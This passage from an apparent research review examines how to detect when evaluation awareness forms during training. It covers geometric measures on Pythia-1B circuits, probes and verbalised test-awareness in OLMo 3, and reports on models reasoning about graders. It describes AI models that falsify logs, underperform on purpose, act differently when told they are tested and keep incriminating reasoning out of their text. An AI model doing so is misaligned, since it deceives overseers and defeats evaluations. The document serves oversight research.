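The model reads strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", and has to predict each closing bracket. The main experiments used four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. The standard solution is a stack, a list of the brackets still open with the most recent on top. Each opening bracket is added to the top of the stack, and each closing bracket must match the top one, which is then removed. Researchers can calculate the exact contents of the stack at every position, so they know what to look for inside the network.

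Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each position separately), which makes 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints. Ji and colleagues ablated each component, then restored components to an ablated model until it regained 80% of its original score. With probes and finer interventions, they assigned 26 components to five steps:

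1. The first MLP and all eight heads in the first layer encode the current token.

2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next few layers update the stack.

3. Five later heads read which type of bracket is on top.

4. One MLP turns that type into the matching closer.

5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

The evidence for the stack is strong. When the researchers took the second group's outputs and removed the 24 directions in activation space that encode the stack, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they removed 24 random directions instead, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%.

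Even at the end of training, Pythia-1B picks the correct closing bracket only about 60% of the time. It fails mainly because it often predicts another opening bracket, which is usually legal too. The model learns the skill gradually, so the experiment tests whether geometry follows a slowly strengthening circuit, and it has little bearing on abrupt transitions.

### Fisher information and what lies beyond it

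Suppose we change a component's parameters by a small amount u. Let K(u) be the resulting change in the model's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. K is zero when u is zero and never negative, so the checkpoint is an exact minimum of K even in the middle of training. Near that minimum, K rises like a parabola:

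K(u) ≈ ½ · uᵀFu

The matrix F is the Fisher information, which describes how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the predictions. Its eigenvalues μ are the curvatures in the estimator's formula from the second section. Ji and colleagues call half the sum of these curvatures the Fisher trace, A.

The Fisher information, F, can fall because a model has become more confident, with no change in how it works. In a one-parameter example, a model chooses between two closers, and the parameter is the log-odds of the first. If the model gives the first closer probability p, F is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, a drop by a factor of 25.

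The parabola is only an approximation. If u is random, with a typical size r in each direction, the average of K is

r² · A + r⁴ · B + smaller terms

Odd powers of r disappear because u and −u are equally likely. The quartic coefficient B describes the first departure from the parabola. For example, K(u) = ½u² + u⁴ has the same Fisher information as ½u² alone, but the quartic term adds 6% to the average when r = 0.1 and is six times as large as the parabola's contribution when r = 1. The estimate reflects the curvature at the checkpoint less as the draws get farther from it.

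The LLC estimate splits in the same way. Its Fisher part is ½ · Σ aμ/(aμ + γ) and its correction is approximately aB/γ², where a is the inverse temperature and γ is the localisation strength. Ji and colleagues measured both using only small displacements that hardly change the predictions, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats, a change in loss of at most 0.1 nats and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. Within these limits, the correction was typically 0.032% of the estimate when a/γ was 10,000, so the LLC estimate depends almost entirely on curvature close to these checkpoints.

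As in the second section, a small a/γ makes the estimate proportional to the Fisher trace, while a large one makes it a count of the directions with curvature above γ/a. In Pythia-1B, this count did not level off at the true LLC, as it should in theory. As the ratio approached a million, each tenfold increase raised the count about fourfold, and beyond a million the count grew even faster. There are always more directions with slightly smaller curvatures, so no setting gives a single correct number of constrained directions.

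### Does the geometry change when the circuit does?

To measure a component's causal effect, Ji and colleagues set its output to zero and calculated the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions. They then used rank correlations to test whether this effect and the component's geometry changed together from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The last column replaces each component's own causal effect with the median effect across the model.

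| Measurement | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | Against the model-wide median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions (a/γ = 1,000,000) | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace had a reasonably high median correlation of 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. But a component's trace followed the model-wide trend almost exactly as closely as it followed that component's own effect. Its correlation with the effect of a randomly chosen other component was 0.26. The trace does contain some component-specific information, since for 82% of components the correlation with their own effect was higher than in most mismatched pairings, but a rise in one head's Fisher trace mostly shows that the whole model is changing.

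The count is more specific to the component, but it tracks causal change in the 118 components outside the circuit and hardly at all in the 26 inside it, which matter most. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. For example, if a direction's curvature grows from 1 to 10 and the threshold is a millionth, that direction adds one half to the count both before and after. The trace would increase, but it mostly reflects the model-wide trend.

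The gain Fisher seems to solve both problems. It measures how sharply the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly stronger or weaker. This is a very mild ablation, so its agreement with full ablation is unsurprising. It is useful because, unlike full ablation, it does not require choosing a replacement for the removed output. It does not reveal what the component computes.

Even a real change in a component's geometry may originate elsewhere in the network. To find the source, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints, taking the component's own weights from one and the layers before or after it from the other. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change in its Fisher trace. Late in training, the trace rose in every type of component, usually because the inputs from earlier layers had changed. Changes in the components' own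 weights would have lowered it slightly. An engineer who examined the flagged component might therefore find nothing new in it.

The circuit also moved. The researchers followed three heads on a simpler task with two bracket types. One head in the eighth layer contributed most at step 1,000, another at step 3,000 and the third at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the score. The number of components needed to recover 80% of the score also fell, from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at the end. If self-knowledge moved in the same way, a monitor fixed on the components that held it in an earlier model could be checking the wrong ones.

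### Why redundant heads escape

Measuring components one at a time can miss their combined effect. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads in the first layer lowered the model's preference for the correct closer (its raw output for the correct closer minus its raw output for an incorrect one) by 2.80. The effects of removing each head separately added up to only 0.08, because the other heads could compensate for its removal.

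A formula with two components, a and b, has the same property:

output = a + b − ab

When a and b are both 1, the output is 1. It stays 1 if either is set to 0, and falls to 0 only if both are set to 0. Near the starting point, the squared error is u²v², where u and v are the changes in a and b. This is the loss for which each refined LLC was zero although the joint LLC was 1/2. Ablating one at a time and measuring refined LLCs therefore both miss the output's dependence on a and b, so agreement between the two methods would not reveal the error.

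In Pythia-1B, changes in the sum of the eight heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight. Measuring the group jointly only partly solves this problem. For a quadratic loss, the joint estimate cannot exceed the sum of the individual ones, and here it was 5.8% lower at the final checkpoint. This shows that the heads interact, but not that removing them together does so much more damage than removing them separately. Between steps 32,000 and 143,000, the joint estimate also rose from 1.80 to 3.90, while the effect on the score of removing the group fell from 2.80 to 1.56.

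Researchers knew to test these eight heads together because the heads share a layer. There are almost four trillion ways to choose eight components out of 144, so nobody can try every group. Ji and colleagues also developed a geometric measure of how pairs of components interact. It correlated with the interactions they found by ablation at about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs, so it may eventually help narrow the search.

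### Natural text and the choice of units

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate ranked the components in a similar order to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and for attention heads alone it fell from 0.51 to −0.18.

This could mean that the agreement depends on an artificial task. But the natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one, and the researchers had not established which circuit the model uses on natural text. The choice of units also had a large effect. The main experiment scaled each change to the typical size of the weights being changed. When Ji and colleagues instead gave every weight the same absolute amount of noise, which also altered the overall scale, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. A true LLC would be the same in both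 units, so the theory gives no basis for choosing between them, and anyone who reads a practical estimate as the LLC has to justify the choice.

### Samplers that leave the neighbourhood

Ji and colleagues checked how far SGLD moves the parameters of Pythia-1B. They ran two chains for each of 24 combinations of checkpoint and target, which was either one component or the whole model. The last column gives the whole model's loss on closing brackets at the end of the chains run at the final checkpoint.

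| Sampler settings | Movement, relative to typical weight | Chains still in the region | Whole-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 0 | – | 1.38 |
| Settings of the researchers' first sweep | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard settings, small steps | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard settings, larger steps | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Extremely strong localisation | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

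After s steps of size η, noise alone has moved each parameter by about √(ηs). For an attention head in the first sweep, that was √(160 × 0.000025), or 0.063, more than twice the size of a typical weight in the model (about 0.024). The spring was far too weak to matter, because even with the standard γ of 100, a parameter that the loss does not constrain would still vary by about 0.1, four times the typical weight.

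A loss of 10.56 means that the sampler had destroyed the model, since spreading probability evenly over all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary would give 10.83. The loss of 0.81 under the standard settings with small steps is lower than the checkpoint's own loss. The sampler had in effect trained the model on the test batch, and the estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases.

Tightening the spring enough to keep each weight within about 5% of its typical size would take a γ of around 700,000. At that strength, the loss would hardly influence the draws, and the sampler would just add a fixed amount of noise, so the result would be a rescaled Fisher trace. Ji and colleagues avoided both problems by fixing the region first and discarding any draws outside it.

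### What this means for earlier estimates

If the sampler breaks the model at every checkpoint, the average loss over the draws is a very high, roughly constant value C. The estimate is then about a · (C − the checkpoint's loss), so it rises whenever the loss falls. In the first sweep of Pythia-1B, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss. This explanation is less complete after step 2,000, where a constant C accounts for 18% of the variation in one version of the task and 49% in the other.

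Some of the earlier results are more exposed to this problem than others. In the two-layer language model, the LLC dipped during the third stage while the loss was still falling, and in the regression model it fell for most of the second half of training while the loss kept improving. If the LLC only mirrored the loss, it would have risen in both cases. Mirroring also cannot explain why the LLC rose by different amounts per unit of regret in the two changes of policy by the agents in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. The results most open to doubt are long, steady rises in the LLC of large models as the loss falls.

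Estimates from a wandering sampler also seem to contain useful information. In Pythia-1B, they tracked the formation of a variable that the circuit needs, the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket. A linear probe read this variable from the activations more accurately as training progressed, and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.46 with the SGLD estimates of individual components after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. None of the careful local measurements tracked the variable's formation. However, the correlation was 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so the estimates followed the slow course of development but could not be used to date any part of it.

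The wandering sampler also ranked all eight of the redundant first-layer heads among the top 23 of the 144 components, which single ablations would not have done. This is encouraging, but the heads may have ranked high only because noise in the first layer disturbs everything after it.

Results in other networks support the same conclusion. Hitchcock and Hoogland got accurate estimates in deep linear networks, though even the largest of these were a tenth the size of Pythia-1B and much simpler. The 9-billion-parameter reward model changed in the direction that its susceptibilities predicted, which would be unlikely if the draws were meaningless. Ji and colleagues tested plain SGLD, whereas much of the work on large models uses a version that adapts the step size for each parameter. Nobody has reported how far that version moves the weights of a billion-parameter model, although checking would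 take little compute.

It seems fair to treat estimates at this scale as a measure of how badly a model responds to large random damage. This measure can be informative about the model's structure, but the theorems about the LLC do not apply to it, and researchers have to establish its value by testing it against things they can measure independently.

### Compressibility as an independent check

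One such test compares the estimates with how far a model can be compressed. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, rounded the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to ever coarser grids, until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. If a model has a high LLC, few nearby settings keep the loss low, so it should need a finer grid. For a model with d parameters and a tolerated rise in loss of ε, their theory gives the bits needed per parameter as roughly

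(λ / d) · log₂(1/ε)

As the theory predicts, checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs needed more grid values. Over a wide range of checkpoints, a straight line explained at least 98% of the variation within each model. Compression doesn't use SGLD, so this result is an independent check on the LLC estimates.

This check is weaker than the 98% figure suggests. Both quantities rise during training, and any two steadily rising curves plotted against each other will lie close to a line. Urdshals and colleagues note that the plots look similar when the training step replaces the LLC. They also left some checkpoints out of the fits. The theory predicts a linear relationship with the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of grid values, but the observed relationship is linear in the number of grid values itself. The relationship was looser for other kinds of compression. For example,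 when they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, it flattened out late in training for the largest model.

The absolute values of the LLC estimates are certainly wrong. They are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. Taken literally, an LLC of 500 in the largest model would mean that less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter is enough. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the serious problems with current practice, along with the unexplained influence of the inverse temperature.

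Researchers could run a sharper test by training several copies of a model for the same number of steps, giving some of them random strings to memorise, and predicting from the LLC alone which copies would tolerate the least rounding.

The result that may matter most for an alarm is that the estimated LLC rose smoothly throughout the period studied in all the models with 160 million parameters or more. Only the three smallest models departed from this, and in one of them a very high estimate probably reflects an unstable training run. Pythia models acquire new abilities during this period, so either these form gradually or one number for the whole model is too coarse to show them. Either way, an alarm that waits for a turning point in the whole-model LLC would not have gone off.

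### Experts and routers

Many of the largest current models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many alternative sub-networks, called experts. This saves computation but complicates the geometry.

The theory behind the LLC assumes that the loss is a smooth function of the parameters, which is not true of a model with a router. If the router scores one expert at 2.00 and another at 1.99, a tiny change in its parameters can send the token to the other expert, and the loss on that token jumps. Such jumps may average out over a very large amount of data, but SGLD uses small batches. Researchers could study a smooth version in which every expert contributes a little, but *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) transfers results about the loss landscape between the two versions only under extra conditions on the slopes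 and curvatures.

The share of tokens an expert receives causes a second problem, even if routing is otherwise well behaved. Suppose an expert processes 1% of all tokens and has a direction with a curvature of 500 on those tokens. The direction's curvature in the average loss is then only 5. With a = 30 and γ = 300, as in the Pythia study, the threshold is 10 and the direction contributes 0.17 to the estimate. If the router begins to send the expert 4% of all tokens, the curvature becomes 20 and the contribution doubles to 0.33, even though the expert has not changed. Researchers could correct for this by measuring each expert on a fixed number of its own tokens, but they would miss a change in which tokens it receives, and that change might be important.

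### Whose loss?

Pythia models are trained only to predict the next token. A chat model is trained on several objectives in succession, and the LLC depends on the loss used to define it.

One option is to use a single loss for the entire run. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* argues that such direct comparisons are valid, but it assumes that each model is near a local minimum of the chosen loss. Reinforcement learning moves a chat model away from the minimum of its pretraining loss.

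Even a short distance is enough to spoil the estimate. Ji and colleagues derive a formula for a parabola with a curvature of 1 whose minimum lies a distance b from the checkpoint. With a = 30 and γ = 300, it gives

0.045 − 2.6 · b²

The true LLC is 0.5, and the estimate becomes negative once b exceeds about 0.13. A slow drift away from the old minimum would therefore look like a steady fall in complexity, even if the model had not become simpler.

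Developers could instead switch to the new objective at each stage. The checkpoints would then be closer to a minimum, but the estimate would jump at every switch because the measurement had changed. A model is also likely to learn that it is an assistant with a training process around these switches, so an alarm that ignored them to avoid false positives might miss the event it was meant to detect.

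The third option is to measure changes in the model's own predictions, as in the Pythia-1B study. This works with any objective and is probably the best choice for a chat model. However, the measurement is relative to the model's current behavior, so Fisher information can fall when a model becomes more certain of its answers, even if its internal structure stays the same, as in the example of the two closers. Post-training may well make a model more certain. Someone also has to choose the prompts. Urdshals and colleagues write that their framework does not yet explain abilities gained in post-training, and the Pythia-1B circuit comes from pretraining alone, so there is no large-scale evidence for any of the three options in the stages where evaluation awareness seems most likely to matter.

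Another disadvantage of checkpoints from the middle of a frontier run is that the spread of the loss across the draws, which Cai used instead of the average, is very sensitive to noise from small batches. In the small image classifiers, this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected measure at epoch 40 and completely hid the later rise. Cai removed it by evaluating the same parameters on many separate batches, which takes little compute for a small network but a lot for a large one.

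### Cost and false alarms

One estimate of the whole-model LLC for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a model with 100 times as many parameters would need about 350 chip-hours per estimate, or 35,000 for 100 checkpoints. A frontier developer could afford that. But the estimates for the 6.9-billion-parameter model used only four chains of 100 steps each, which may be too short to converge. In the first SGLD sweep of Pythia-1B, the loss was usually still rising over the last 60 draws, so reliable estimates could take far longer.

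Measuring every component at every checkpoint, however, would require processing nearly twice as much text as training the model did. The Pythia-1B study covers 144 components at 154 checkpoints, or 22,176 pairs. With 400 draws for each pair, SGLD would need about 8.9 million sampling steps. At the batch size that Urdshals and colleagues used, 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the sampler would process about 580 billion tokens. Pythia-1B was trained on roughly 300 billion.

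Developers could save most of this by checking fewer components or spacing out the checkpoints, but wide gaps delay the alarm. They could also use measurements that need little compute, such as the gain Fisher, to decide where to look more closely. That would work only for changes those measurements detect, and it would still miss redundant groups.

Taking so many measurements also produces false alarms. If a test flags 1% of the pairs in which nothing relevant has happened, it would produce about 222 false flags over 22,176 pairs. If a circuit for self-knowledge formed in 20 components and the test caught all of them, 20 of the 242 flags would be real. A model with thousands of experts would have many more components to check and proportionally more false flags.

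Requiring several flags at once would help. With 144 components and a 1% error rate, an average checkpoint has between one and two false flags. If the errors were independent, the chance that any checkpoint in the run had eight or more would be only about 2%, and the circuit in the example would still set off the alarm. But they are unlikely to be independent. In Pythia-1B, the Fisher traces of two components typically had a rank correlation of 0.91 over training, so a shift that affects the whole model, such as growing confidence or a change in the data, could flag dozens of components together. To learn how often that happens, developers would need control runs in which no self-knowledge forms, and even one extra run is extremely expensive at frontier scale.

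## Evaluation awareness traced directly in OLMo 3

Researchers can also find when evaluation awareness forms by examining a model's activations and written reasoning at successive checkpoints, without measuring the loss landscape. OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, suits this because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. A working geometric detector should agree with these direct measurements, but the measurements do not all change at the same time.

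### Three measurements at four checkpoints

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models as base models and after each stage of post-training (supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning). It also tested the finished versions of four other open-weight models.

They built a linear probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an AI evaluator. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the two activations at the last token:

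v = (1/16) · Σ ( activation for the real user − activation for the evaluator )

The probe scores a new prompt by the position of its activation along the direction v. The probe was tested on whether this score separated questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from messages that real users sent to ChatGPT.

The study also measured verbalised awareness, meaning signs in a model's output that it suspects it is being tested. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each checkpoint. A grade of 0 means no sign of awareness, 1 means a weak or ambiguous sign, 2 means explicit awareness, and 3 means the model adapts its strategy to the test.

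Finally, they steered the models by adding a multiple of v to the activations while the models wrote, and checked whether the average grade changed. Steering can show that a direction influences the output, which a probe alone cannot.

### A direction that exists before post-training

At all four checkpoints, the probe at its best layer ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random user message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It improved considerably with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. Reporting only the best layer overstates the result, since it was picked from 32 layers in the 7B model and 64 in the 32B model, and at several layers the ranking was worse than chance. But probes with random directions did not do as well.

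Heidari and colleagues then compared v between checkpoints using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between any two of the three later checkpoints was at least 0.998, an angle of less than four degrees. Between the base model and the later checkpoints, it was 0.72 (about 44 degrees) in the 7B model and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) in the 32B model. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have adjusted a distinction that the base model already made, and later training barely changed it.

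This stability may not be specific to evaluation awareness. If preference optimisation and reinforcement learning change a network's weights only slightly, the directions for unrelated contrasts, such as polite and rude requests, may have been just as stable. The direction may also have turned during fine-tuning simply because the network was learning the chat format. The probe reads the last token of a prompt in that format, and a base model has had much less training on it.

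Steering had some effect at every stage, but how the effect changed from stage to stage depended on the model. In the 7B model, the largest increase in the average grade grew with each stage and reached about 0.7 points after reinforcement learning. The 32B model did not follow this pattern, although the paper's abstract describes the growth as general. It responded most strongly as a base model, less after the next two stages, and somewhat more again after reinforcement learning, when the largest increase was about 0.2 points. The strongest steering added a vector as long as an average activation. Steering that strongly towards "AI evaluator" might just make evaluation a more likely topic, so the effect does not show that the model uses the direction without steering.

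### Tests or the layout of tests?

Devbunova's objection from the first section, that a probe may detect the layout of a benchmark rather than a test, applies here too. The false alarm rate on rewritten user messages stayed above 94% at every layer reported, so the problem was not specific to one layer. Answers that the rewriting model had accidentally left in the questions don't explain the false alarms either, because the rate was lower, between 55% and 70%, before Devbunova removed those answers.

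The OLMo 3 probe is less exposed to this problem because the two prompts in each pair have the same layout. But the prompts used to test it still differ in topic, style and length, so the improvement at supervised fine-tuning might reflect better recognition of what benchmark questions look like. Researchers could check this by repeating the test at each checkpoint with all four combinations of layout and purpose, the remedy that largely worked for Devbunova. If the improvement disappeared, fine-tuning would have made the model better at recognizing a layout.

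Devbunova also ran the original and corrected probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test safety training. Neither probe flagged any of the prompts as a test, but OLMo 3 often mentions testing when it reasons about such requests. The comparison is loose because the probes came from a different model, Llama 3.1. Still, a probe for academic questions may well detect something different from a search for remarks about being tested.

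### What the models wrote

The share of outputs with any sign of awareness rose during training in both OLMo 3 models. The table gives percentages of the 3,000 outputs.

| Stage | 7B: any sign | 7B: grade 2 or 3 | 32B: any sign | 32B: grade 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.73 | 0.17 | 3.37 | 0.07 |
| Preference optimisation | 2.50 | 0.23 | 3.83 | 0.13 |
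| Reinforcement learning | 3.23 | 0.20 | 6.10 | 0.13 |

The rise from 0.9% to 6.1% in the 32B model consists entirely of weak or ambiguous signs. The number of outputs graded higher than that fell from 16 to 4. The later models also have more room for a passing remark about tests, because they write out their reasoning while the base model answers directly. These figures are good evidence that such remarks became more common, but they do not show that the model became more certain it was being tested.

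The probe hardly predicted which outputs contained these signs. Across all layers and models, the rank correlation between probe score and grade stayed below 0.19. A low value is partly inevitable when nearly every grade is 0. If a share p of the outputs has a nonzero grade, and we ignore differences among those grades, even a perfect predictor can reach only

√( 3 · p · (1 − p) )

For the finished 7B model, p is 0.0323 and the limit is 0.31. Random directions are a more informative comparison. The probe's highest correlation in this model was 0.159, against 0.124 for random directions, and in four of the six models the probe did worse than random directions. All the prompts were benchmark questions, so the probe had to predict differences among tests, which is harder than telling tests from real use. Even so, an alarm based on the probe and one based on the written output would flag mostly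 different prompts.

### A closer look at each stage

In June 2026, two researchers published a more detailed history of the 32B model in a forum post. They had each checkpoint answer 444 requests from five safety benchmarks, eight times each. The requests included harmful questions, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and tasks that misuse an AI agent. Another language model then checked whether the reasoning in each answer raised the possibility of an evaluation.

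Such remarks stayed rare across five checkpoints of pretraining, reaching about 1.2% of the reasoning at the last one. The model mainly improved at writing reasoning in the requested format, which it did in 0% of outputs at first and 68% later. But the finished base model mentioned tests about 15% of the time. In an informal follow-up, a reader tested the checkpoints in between and traced most of this jump to the data used for long-context training, a late stage of base training that teaches the model to handle long texts. If that is right, one of the largest increases came before the model had any training as an assistant.

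Remarks about tests had become much more common by step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, then declined slightly during the rest of the stage. Preference optimisation reduced them sharply. They increased again during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. Between steps 50 and 2,300, they became about 1.5 times as common on average, and 2 to 2.5 times as common on Fortress, the most realistic of the five benchmarks.

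A comparison of two released models supports the last result. OLMo 3.1 Think has the same base model and training data as OLMo 3 Think but about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it mentions tests roughly twice as often.

The two studies disagree about how preference optimisation affects verbalised awareness in the 32B model. Heidari and colleagues found a small increase, from 3.37% to 3.83%, which is within sampling error, while the forum post reports a sharp fall. The studies used different requests and different judges, so each could be right for its own prompts. Their estimates for the base model differ even more, at 0.9% and about 15%. The point in training at which verbalised awareness appears evidently depends on the prompts used to test for it.

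The results also depend on how the judges define evaluation awareness. In some of the passages flagged in the forum study, the model's reasoning raises the possibility that a user is probing its limits. That is a reasonable suspicion about a stranger who asks for help with a crime, and it differs from suspecting that the developers have staged the whole situation. A reader also worried that the judge had changed between stages, which could have created an artificial jump at fine-tuning, but the researchers replied that they had used the same judge for all the published results.

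To learn whether the remarks affect behaviour, the researchers compared answers to the same request with and without them. Using the same request matters because requests that make a model suspicious are often ones it would refuse anyway. The link between suspicion and refusal seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied widely between checkpoints, and supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on it.

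### Why preference optimisation reduced the remarks

The researchers looked for an explanation in the training data. They found 6,735 safety requests that appeared in both the fine-tuning data and the preference data, and counted remarks about tests in the answers. Such remarks appeared in 21% of the fine-tuning answers, which came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the preference data, they appeared in 8% of the preferred answers, which came from a large Qwen3 model, and 1.6% of the rejected answers, which came from a small one.

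Judging by the first figure, the rise at fine-tuning may have happened simply because OLMo 3 copied the habit from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suggested that the fall at the next stage came from the model now learning from answers with fewer such remarks.

Commenters objected that this is not how direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used here, works. DPO rewards a model for favouring the preferred answer over the rejected one, so what should matter is the difference between the two. Suppose that an answer either mentions a test or does not, and that training changes only the probability θ of a mention. Let c and r be the shares of preferred and rejected answers with a mention, drawn independently. The loss is then lowest when

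logit(θ) = logit(θ₀) + (1/β) · ( logit(c) − logit(r) )

Here logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ), θ₀ is the probability before this stage, and β is a positive constant that controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. With c = 0.08 and r = 0.016, the last bracket is about +1.7, so DPO should make mentions more common, whatever their frequency was before. If β were 1, a model that mentioned tests in 20% of its answers before DPO would mention them in 57% afterward.

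The objection holds within the model, but the commenters themselves called that model a caricature. DPO acts on whole answers, and remarks about tests may occur alongside other habits, such as long deliberation, that training on the preference data discourages. An experiment could check this by repeating the stage with only pairs in which neither answer mentions a test. If the remarks still became rarer, their frequency in the preference data could not be the cause.

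Copying cannot explain the increase during reinforcement learning in the same way, because the model learns from its own attempts. The researchers couldn't examine these attempts because the developers did not release them. One commenter suspected that the increase came from the programs that check the model's answers. If a program accepts only some correct answers, a model can earn more reward by guessing which ones the program accepts.

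### Reasoning about graders and oversight

In March 2026, OpenAI reported a similar increase from research with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers tracked o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of outputs that mentioned a possible alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this period, although training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

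OpenAI also measured a broader behavior it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about rewards, grading or oversight outside the scenario it was given. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run on its code. It can do this without deciding whether it is in training, under test or in real use. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests.

Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives did matter in one scenario, where signs of evaluation awareness increased during training when the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when a score below the threshold would. Monitoring only the second version would have missed the change.

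The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to graders or overseers outside the story. Reviewers found these uses only by reading many transcripts. An automated search for the word "test" would have undercounted these references, and by more as training went on.

Safety training later had very different effects in different scenarios. These are the percentages of outputs before it and in the released model:

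| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |

In the log scenario, the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have kept reasoning about oversight without writing it down. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell these apart. A measurement of internal structure would be most valuable in this case, because both explanations are consistent with a fall in verbalised awareness.

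### Recent models

Verbalised awareness is probably becoming a less reliable guide to whether a model recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the next version showed more signs of recognising tests.

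Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity as well as its text. For each transcript of an automated audit, a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treats the situation as a test, and scores of 6 or more mean that this awareness is linked to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look safer than it is.

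A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they often cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7% of attempts, while cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result, which peralice calls very tentative, concerns what a model does when told about a test, not whether it can recognise one. But acting on such knowledge is part of situational awareness, and these two successive models differed sharply in how they acted, although both could read the added line.

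All these findings come from comparing finished models, so they can't show when in training the differences arose. OLMo 3 remains more useful for that question, although its training differs from that of frontier models.

### Amount and pattern can form separately

The measurements so far are mostly averages over many prompts. Research on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion without new evidence, shows what an average can hide. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked sycophancy across 741 checkpoints of 30 models, including OLMo 3.

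Each trial begins with a short moral account, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers insert a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had already given it. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The researchers measure yielding as how much more often the model abandons the first verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

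In the 7B OLMo 3 model, this amount rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions late in base training. Post-training then raised it in the reasoning version (Think) and lowered it in the ordinary chat version (Instruct), by roughly 15 points or less in each case. Anyone who followed only the average would conclude that sycophancy had mostly formed before post-training.

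The pattern of which questions make the model yield most formed later. Huang and Cai used each checkpoint to predict the finished model's pattern across 240 questions. After accounting for how often the checkpoint changed its verdict without pressure, they calculated the share of the remaining prediction error that its pattern of yielding removed. A share of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

| Checkpoint used for the prediction | Think | Instruct |
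|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.91 | 0.92 |

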